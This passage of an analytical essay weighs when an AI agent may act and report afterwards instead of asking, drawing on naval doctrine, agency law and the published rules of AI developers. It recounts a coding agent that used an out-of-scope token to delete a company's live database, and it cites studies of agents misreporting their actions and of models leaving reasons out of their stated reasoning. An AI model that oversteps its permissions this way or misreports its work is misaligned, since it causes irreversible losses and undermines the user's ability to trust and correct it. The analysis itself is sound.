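> "Disk use is down to 79% because I moved the 200 GB folder of old experiments to the archive. I assumed you wouldn't need it before the release. I can put it back whenever you like."

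The release goes ahead on time, and she can read the message when it suits her.

### Announcing, acting and reporting

Acting and then reporting differs from announcing a plan and proceeding unless someone objects. If the agent writes "I'll archive the old experiments at five o'clock unless you tell me not to", the user can stop it before anything happens. If it reports afterwards, she can object only once the files have been archived. Without any report, she may find out months later when she looks for them.

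US Navy officers use the standard phrase "unless otherwise directed" (UNODIR) to tell a superior what they are about to do, and they do it unless the superior objects. The practice is part of a doctrine called command by negation, which developed in the 1980s, when naval warfare had become too fast for one commander to direct every ship. Under this doctrine, the commander has to respond only to the plans he wants to stop.

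David Marquet, who commanded the submarine USS Santa Fe from 1999 to 2001, had his officers use a similar phrase. In his book *Turn the Ship Around!*, he says they stopped asking for permission and began telling him "I intend to", followed by the plan, such as submerging the ship. He normally answered "Very well". At first he often had to ask whether a plan was safe, so the officers learned to include the checks they had already made. A podcast host credits this leadership style with taking the boat from the worst in the fleet to the best, according to a transcript published by the US military's media service DVIDS. But the approach had gone badly when Marquet tried it as a young officer on another submarine, so it seems to depend on more than the wording.

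Marquet's officers knew he had heard them because he answered. With UNODIR, silence may mean the superior agrees or that he hasn't read the message. Likewise, the build server's user may be silent because she is on a plane. If the agent announces at 4:58 what it will do at 5:00, it is in effect acting first and reporting afterwards, because an announcement helps only if she has a realistic chance to object.

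The navy has long accepted that too, within limits. An officer whose orders no longer fit the situation asks for new ones if there is time. If there isn't, he does what he believes his superior would want, then reports the change and the circumstances behind it as soon as possible.

For an AI agent, a report can replace a question if four conditions hold:

- The requester can undo the action.
- She will read the report before it is too late to undo it.
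- The report is accurate.
- The report names the assumption as well as the result.

### An action she can undo

Archiving the folder meets this condition, but enlarging the disk doesn't, because the provider won't let her shrink it. Some actions are only partly reversible. If Meta's agent had immediately told Matt Robb that it had sold his keyboard, he could have cancelled the pickup, but the buyer would still have had his address.

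An agent can also be wrong about what it can undo. This happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, where the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

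The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it within nine seconds.

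When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken. This didn't help Crane's customers, the rental businesses that had no record of their bookings when people arrived to collect cars the next day, a Saturday. Crane spent that day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails. The newest backup he could use was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

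Railway later recovered the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and writes that PocketOS has all its data back. The deletion still fails the condition, because neither Crane nor the agent could undo it and no one could get the lost Saturday back. Neither account suggests that the agent's explanation helped with the recovery.

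Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited permissions, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. More importantly, Abdelwahab concedes that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. If the agent's deletion had come with that delay, a prompt report would have given Crane time to save the database. Railway has since added the delay to the programming interface.

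An agent therefore has to confirm that it can undo the exact command it is about to run, even if people can usually undo actions of that kind.

The request in the PocketOS case was clear. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its rules forbade destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, but the rule's purpose obviously covers it. The agent should have asked or found another way to fix the credential, no matter how good its report would have been.

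### A report she reads in time

Suppose the only place to put the experiments is temporary storage that the provider wipes after a week. Moving the folder there takes almost no time, and bringing it back takes 20 minutes. As before, there is a 20% chance that the user wants the outputs, and reproducing them would take 600 minutes. If *q* is the probability that she reads the report within the week, acting and reporting has an expected loss of

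0.2 × [20*q* + 600(1 − *q*)] = 120 − 116*q* minutes,

ignoring the moment it takes to read the report.

Asking first takes 10 minutes of her time. If she wants the folder, the agent can use the same storage and bring the folder back after the release, so the expected loss is 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 minutes. Acting and reporting is better only if *q*, the chance that she reads the report, is above about 91%. Compared with asking, it saves her 10 minutes if she is certain to read the report, but leaves her about 13 minutes worse off if the chance is 80%.

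The agent can raise that probability by sending the report where she will see it and putting the deadline in the first line. It can also restore the folder on the sixth day if she hasn't replied. A permanent archive is better still, because a late report then does little harm.

Reversing an action tends to get harder over time. If a colleague changes three scripts to read the experiments from the archive, moving the folder back will break those scripts. The agent should report soon after it acts, even when the user doesn't have to decide that week.

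### A report she can rely on

Agents sometimes misreport what they did. Misreporting made up 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found in Reddit posts, and some agents in the AgentAbstain tests took an action and then claimed to have declined it. A false report can be worse than no report because it gives the user a reason not to check what the agent did.

The harness can provide part of the report without relying on the model. It can list the files the agent moved, the commands it ran and the money it spent. It can also compare the system before and after, as UnderSpecBench does to grade its runs. The user can then spot a false statement in the model's own report, such as that it deleted nothing.

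However, no one can confirm from a log why the agent acted. The command that deleted PocketOS's database is on record, but the claim that the agent "guessed" comes only from its own later account. Live Science cautions that although the statement reads like a confession, AI systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and can be inclined to appease the user. Crane was demanding an explanation from an agent whose instructions apparently included a rule against guessing, so it was likely to admit guessing whatever had happened.

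Experiments give further reason for doubt, because they show that a model can give a plausible account of its reasons that omits an important one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39% of the time. Both models are now old, though, and explaining an answer is not the same as reporting an action.

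It would help if the agent wrote down its assumption before acting. At that point the agent doesn't know how things will turn out or what the user will want to hear, so it has less opportunity to fit the explanation to the result. The note may still be incomplete, but the user can compare it with the log.

### Naming the assumption

Even if accurate, the report "Freed 200 GB, disk use now 79%" would leave the user unaware that the agent had made a choice about her experiments. She can't correct a wrong assumption if she doesn't know the agent made one.

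In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often deep research agents state their assumptions. These agents search for sources and write long answers with citations. To learn what people leave out of their questions, the team first studied three junior researchers who used such an agent for two weeks and reworded any question that got a disappointing answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording included information missing from the first. The first wording lacked a limit on scope, such as a time period or population, in 45% of those 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

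Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification instead of answering, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. These are the results for the questions with the most information removed, from the lowest to the highest of the three benchmarks:

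| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Agents usually failed to notice gaps, and an agent can't report an assumption it doesn't know it has made. When DR Tulu and Tongyi did notice a gap, they nearly always stated an assumption instead of asking. GPT-5.4 was more likely to ask, and on one benchmark it asked more than twice as often as it stated an assumption. Other agents may do better, since DR Tulu and Tongyi are fairly small models and the study left out commercial research products because they don't show their searches.

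The sorting may also make the agents look better than they were, because it was based on their recorded reasoning as well as their final answers. Some of the assumptions may have appeared only in reasoning that a user wouldn't read.

Removing the most information lowered the agents' average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Yet for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited documents that supported the agent's claims did not change significantly. When a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked the citations in such an answer might find nothing wrong with them.

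In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed no gap, which seems to count against stating assumptions. But Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, where any guess is less likely to be right.

The scoring also couldn't detect the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can correct it. It compared each answer with the original question, so a wrong assumption lowered the score by the same amount whether or not the answer stated it. For example, one question asked about the nets that a particular species of fungus makes to trap its prey. When the researchers replaced the species with "a fungus", DR Tulu explained that it would cover two different biological systems. A real user would have seen straight away what to correct, but the score fell from 0.75 to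 0.25.

She would have seen the agent's explanation only if it came early. Wen and colleagues point out that someone who discovers the problem after reading a long report has to work out what went wrong, reword the request and wait for the agent to redo the research. An agent should therefore state its most consequential assumption first. If thirty minor ones come before it, she may stop reading before she reaches the one about her experiments.

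### Approval after the fact

Suppose the agent had deleted the folder and the user replied, "Great, thanks." That reply would not necessarily mean the deletion had been authorized. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a careful account of this kind of approval after the fact.

If an agent does something without authority, the principal (the person the agent acts for) can ratify it. Under chapter 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, she does this by showing that she accepts the act's legal consequences, or by behaving in a way that reasonably suggests she does, such as knowingly keeping the proceeds. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools, not agents, so for AI agents ratification is only an analogy.

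Imagine a gallery owner whose assistant may sell prints but not paintings. While she is away, he sells a painting for $9,000 in the gallery's name and promises the buyer free restoration for ten years. The owner can refuse the sale or ratify it, but ratification has limits:

- She has to accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep the $9,000 and reject the promise.
- She has to act in time. If the buyer has already withdrawn, she can't revive the sale by approving it.
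- She has to know the material facts. If the assistant told her only the price, and she had no idea that anything was missing, her approval doesn't bind her. If she knew that she hadn't heard all the terms and approved anyway, it may.

A valid ratification gives the sale the same legal effects as if the assistant had been authorized from the start. But he had no authority when he made the sale, and the owner was free to refuse it. If she ratifies it only to avoid a loss, such as a dispute with an important customer, he still can't use her approval to defend himself against her claim. The prospect of ratification also doesn't relieve an agent of the duty to interpret instructions reasonably before acting.

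The knowledge requirement also applies well to the build server. If the agent didn't mention that the outputs took three weeks to produce, the user was thanking it for the free space and hadn't approved the loss. Even if she knew everything and was content, her approval covered only that deletion, not the next one. Predicting that she will approve a deletion doesn't authorize it either.

### Finished work is hard to refuse

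She may also approve partly because the work is already done. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed a similar tendency in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They asked people to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing how to invest it. In some versions he had left cash, while in others he had already put much of the money into one of the options. People chose an option more often when much of the money was already in it, even though the instructions described the costs of switching as insignificant.

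The user didn't choose to archive her experiments, just as the heirs didn't choose their uncle's shares. But the folder is already in the archive when she first hears about it, so leaving it there is easiest. Some of this inertia is reasonable, because moving files back takes work. Even so, her silence is weak evidence that she would have agreed beforehand. A developer who counted only how often users reversed an agent's actions would overestimate how often the agent had guessed right.

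This matters most when she has not made up her mind, because she may then accept what the agent did. If she firmly wants the outputs, she will ask for them back as soon as she reads the report. Acting first and reporting afterwards therefore works best when she already has a view, since she is likely to correct the agent if it guessed wrongly.

The agent should therefore report an unsettled matter as still open. "I've archived the experiments for now, and you can decide later whether to keep them" leaves her more freedom than "I've cleaned up your old experiments". The agent should also make reversing the action as easy as accepting it, for example by offering to restore the folder if she replies with one word.

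## What agency law and AI developers tell agents to do

In agency law, approval after the fact matters only when a human agent acted without authority, so courts usually start by asking whether the instructions covered what the agent did. Courts have dealt with that question for centuries, while AI developers have only recently begun to write rules for it.

### What a principal has authorized

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a human agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to act that way. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, part of a free online law textbook, stresses that the belief must also rest on something the principal said or did, so a lucky guess about what she wants is not enough.

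Under Section 2.02, this authority covers what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when he decides how to act. Open Casebook gives the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes. He doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but he can't open a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

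If the agent knows what the principal meant, he has to follow that meaning. Otherwise, he has to interpret her as a reasonable person in his position would, given the circumstances he has notice of and his duty of loyalty. If an agent had seen the build server user's message about keeping the folder for a paper, it couldn't rely on a broader reading of "get the build server below 80%".

Comment d on section 2.02 explains why authority extends to incidental acts. A principal who wants something done normally wants the agent to take the necessary steps, even if she hasn't listed them. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes Dye v. Tamko, in which a federal court relied on this comment. Homeowners had hired roofers, who ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the outside. The court held that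 the terms, which required arbitration instead of a lawsuit, bound the homeowners.

Comment h adds that even when instructions leave room for discretion, an act's consequences can cast doubt on whether the principal authorized it. Before taking an incidental step with serious legal effects, an agent should consider whether someone in the principal's situation would expect it. In Ping v. Beverly Enterprises (2012), a woman with a general power of attorney admitted her mother to a nursing home and signed an optional arbitration agreement. Kentucky's Supreme Court cited this comment and held that she had no authority to waive her mother's right to go to court. The US Supreme Court later struck down a stricter Kentucky rule that singled out such agreements, but left state courts free to interpret powers of attorney in the ordinary way.

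The two cases can be reconciled because the roofers couldn't install the shingles without opening the packages, while the mother could have entered the home without the agreement. On the build server, clearing caches is like opening the packages. Deleting the experiments is more like signing the agreement, because it has lasting consequences and the agent may be able to find the space elsewhere.

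An agent can have legal authority to do something the principal never considered, as long as a reasonable agent would infer from the principal's instructions that she wanted it done. The homeowners, for example, had probably never thought about the terms on a shingle wrapper.

### Asking a principal who can answer

Section 44 of the 1958 Restatement had a separate rule for ambiguous instructions. Under that rule, an agent who has no reason to notice the ambiguity may act on what he reasonably takes the principal to mean, even if he is wrong. If he has reason to notice it, he is authorized to do only what the principal actually intended, except in an emergency. The 2006 Restatement has no separate section on ambiguity and leaves it to the general test of reasonable belief.

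An English case, Ireland v Livingston (1872), shows how the law can protect an agent who makes a reasonable mistake. A merchant in Liverpool wrote to agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons at his price, and they shipped it while they looked for the rest. He refused it because he had wanted the whole order in one ship. The House of Lords held that his letter could reasonably be read either way, and that he had to accept the sugar because the agents had followed one of those readings in good faith.

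In the 1983 English case European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank, a dispute over a letter of credit, Lord Justice Robert Goff said that an agent can't always rely on his own reading of his instructions. If they are obviously ambiguous, he may have to ask the principal to clarify them before he acts, because modern communications make that easy.

Under the 1958 rule, an agent that notices an ambiguity in its instructions may do only what the principal really intended. If she intended nothing either way, no act can meet that test, so the agent would have to ask or do something that her instructions clearly cover.

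### When nobody can answer

Section 47 of the 1958 Restatement gave a human agent extra authority in an emergency if something unforeseen had happened that the instructions didn't cover, he couldn't practicably contact the principal, and he reasonably believed that his action was necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in his care. The 2006 version has no separate section for this rule. Courts applied similar conditions in two English cases about goods.

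In Springer v Great Western Railway (1921), a railway company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London. Bad weather delayed the ship and a strike delayed the unloading. By then some of the tomatoes had gone bad, so the company sold them locally without consulting the owner. It had to pay him damages because it could have contacted him when the ship arrived.

In Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock (1924), a London firm held furs for a buyer in Romania. The German occupation during the First World War made it impossible to deliver them or contact him, and the firm sold them. The judge held that no emergency justified the sale, because the firm could have put the furs in cold storage until the war ended. He also found that the firm hadn't acted in good faith.

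Both cases apply fairly directly to the folder. An agent that can message the user is like the railway company. If she is on a plane and can't be reached, the agent is closer to the fur merchants, and archiving the folder is the equivalent of cold storage. Missing the 80% target isn't necessarily an emergency. For that, the agent would need to expect a substantial loss, such as a full disk that stops the database from saving customers' orders.

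### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The rules described here are from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026, and the summaries of both mention small edits but no change to the rules on autonomy.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, was mainly about chatbots. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists that version's defaults, including "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". In September 2025, after releasing an agent in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a section on the scope of an agent's autonomy and another on side effects.

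How the model should handle an unclear request now depends on whether it is answering or acting. In a conversation, it can make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When it acts on the user's behalf, it should lean toward caution and minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. To avoid trivial questions, the model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

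OpenAI's section on autonomy requires the user and the model to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant settles several likely doubts in one message by proposing, before it books anything, a total budget of $4,000, a 24-hour deadline and the use of the user's saved travel account. OpenAI also warns against making the scope so narrow that users habitually confirm everything, the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among its own users.

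But no scope can cover every forgotten folder, so the section on side effects is more useful here. The model should prefer actions it can easily reverse itself over ones the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show her the newsletters first and archive the emails instead. Some users would find this irritating after explicitly asking for deletion, but it shows how much weight OpenAI gives to reversibility.

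If doubt remains, the model should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable "across plausible scenarios" and avoid significant risks the user hasn't approved. This helps when the user hasn't decided, because the agent can look for an action she would accept whichever way she decides, without having to predict her decision. Archiving the folder probably meets that standard, but deleting it doesn't.

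### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles for choosing between chatbot replies, and it supplied the rules that He and colleagues tested. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a long document that favours judgment over strict rules. Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, want Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to ask for clarification when the ambiguity is genuine. For example, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

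They also treat excessive questions as a fault, listing unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. On long autonomous tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, the constitution encourages Claude to find a way to ask someone its question, or to make its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It calls for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

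Askell and Carlsmith also discuss instructions whose author failed to anticipate a situation. Suppose a company tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. Claude should first consider whether the company more plausibly wanted formal language or English. If the context doesn't help, it might reply formally in both languages, which is a good solution because the reply is useful under either reading. The agent can't both delete the folder and keep it, but archiving it serves a similar purpose.

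The constitution gives another reason to let the user decide what happens to the folder. It says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Whether to return to a half-abandoned project is one of those decisions, even if the agent could make a decent guess.

Both companies leave the model to judge which ambiguities are genuine and which risks are significant, and models often do this badly in tests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec is partly a target, not a claim that the company's models already behave as it describes, and that ambiguity has worse consequences as models become more capable and more widely used.

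### Telling a model not to ask

Some of OpenAI's advice to developers who build products on its models instead favors acting without asking. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a sample instruction for making the model more persistent: "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". Under this instruction, the model should choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and document it for the user afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* offers the same text as a remedy for a model that can be "overly deferential".

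The instruction justifies this by telling the model that "you can always adjust later". That is usually true of a change to source code, because programmers keep earlier versions, but not of a permanently deleted folder. The prompting guide partly deals with this by advising developers to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones and to state when the model may hand the task back. It suggests that the model should ask at a much lower level of uncertainty when using a tool that deletes files than when using one that searches them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* likewise tells developers to specify when the model should check in, but its sample text contains only the instruction not to ask, so a developer who copies just the sample leaves out the exception.

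Later guides show no steady trend. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.1 includes a prompt that tells a coding agent to lean strongly toward action and make the change when a directive is somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* includes a prompt that lets the model respond to an ambiguous question by asking up to three precise questions or setting out several interpretations with their assumptions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that define the outcome and let the model choose how to reach it. Such prompts may well produce better work, but they also leave more limits unstated. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026) records that OpenAI added guidance for GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

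OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks its rules on scope and side effects at the "root" level, above anything a developer or user writes, so a developer's instruction not to ask doesn't override them. Under these rules, the instruction can stop the agent from asking about the folder, but it can't authorize the agent to delete it. The agent can still archive the folder or leave it alone. This may not hold in practice, because the model has to detect the conflict between a blunt instruction in its prompt and a general rule from its training.

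### The folder under each set of rules

None of these rules mentions old experiments, so applying them takes some judgment. This is roughly how they treat the agent's main options:

| Action | Agency law | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear old caches | Authorized as an incidental step | Within the scope of the task | Allowed, and a question would be needless |
| Archive the folder and tell the user | Probably authorized | Preferred to deletion | Allowed as a clear, reversible choice |
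| Delete the folder when she can answer | Not authorized without asking | Ask first | Ask first |
| Delete it when she can't answer and nothing else would save live data | Probably authorized as an emergency | Not allowed unless the agreed scope covers it | Unclear |

The agreement in the first three rows is reassuring because lawyers and AI developers reached it by different routes. They differ mainly on emergencies. OpenAI allows no exceptions to the agreed scope, even when one seems to be in the user's best interest, and tells the model to notify the user and seek approval. It doesn't explain what the model should do if approval can't arrive in time. The constitution warns Claude against severe or irreversible harm, but in this case either deleting the folder or waiting could cause such harm.

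A human agent with good judgment should have emergency powers. For current AI agents, OpenAI's stricter rule seems safer, since an agent can easily convince itself that there is an emergency when there isn't one. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database to fix a problem with a login credential, which was not an emergency. But a strict rule will sometimes cause an avoidable loss. The user can reduce that risk by including emergencies in the scope, for example by naming folders the agent may delete if the live database is about to fail and she can't be reached.

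### Where the analogy with human agents weakens

The law of authority mostly decides who bears a loss. A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the principal, so he has a financial reason to ask when in doubt. The law treats an AI agent as a tool, with no money or liability. If it wrongly deletes a folder, the user bears the loss unless she has a claim against one of the companies that make or provide it.

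This also makes the law's protection for reasonable mistakes a poor guide for AI agents. The agents in Mauritius had bought sugar for a client, and it would have been harsh to make them keep it because the client's letter was unclear. An AI agent doesn't need that protection, so it should ask in some cases where the law would excuse a person for going ahead.

AI agents also involve more parties. A principal who tells a human agent not to bother her with questions accepts the risk. With an AI agent, a software company may have written that instruction before the user opened the product. Askell and Carlsmith compare such a company to a business that takes on a worker from a staffing agency, where the agency's rules of conduct come first. The comparison explains why the company's instruction has limits. But because the user may never see that instruction, it is weak evidence that she would rather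 lose files than answer a question.

Another difference is how much background the principal and agent share. Section 2.02 refers to a reasonable person in the agent's position, and courts can usually say what such a person would know. The firm in Mauritius, for example, knew the sugar trade. An AI agent may know more about servers in general than any employee, yet less about this server than someone who started last week. But it can read years of logs and messages in minutes. If it has access to those records, it is reasonable to expect it to read them before every clean-up, though it would be unreasonable to expect that of a human assistant.

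Waiting is also much less of a problem for an AI agent. A letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks in the 1860s, and the agents could have lost the sugar while they waited for a reply. Even today, an employee who can't continue without an answer may have to sit idle or switch to other work and lose his place. An AI agent can send a question in seconds, clear caches while it waits, and pick up the task later from its saved state. Having to wait is therefore usually a poor reason for it not to ask. The release deadline and the demands on the user's attention are better reasons, and they apply equally to a human assistant.
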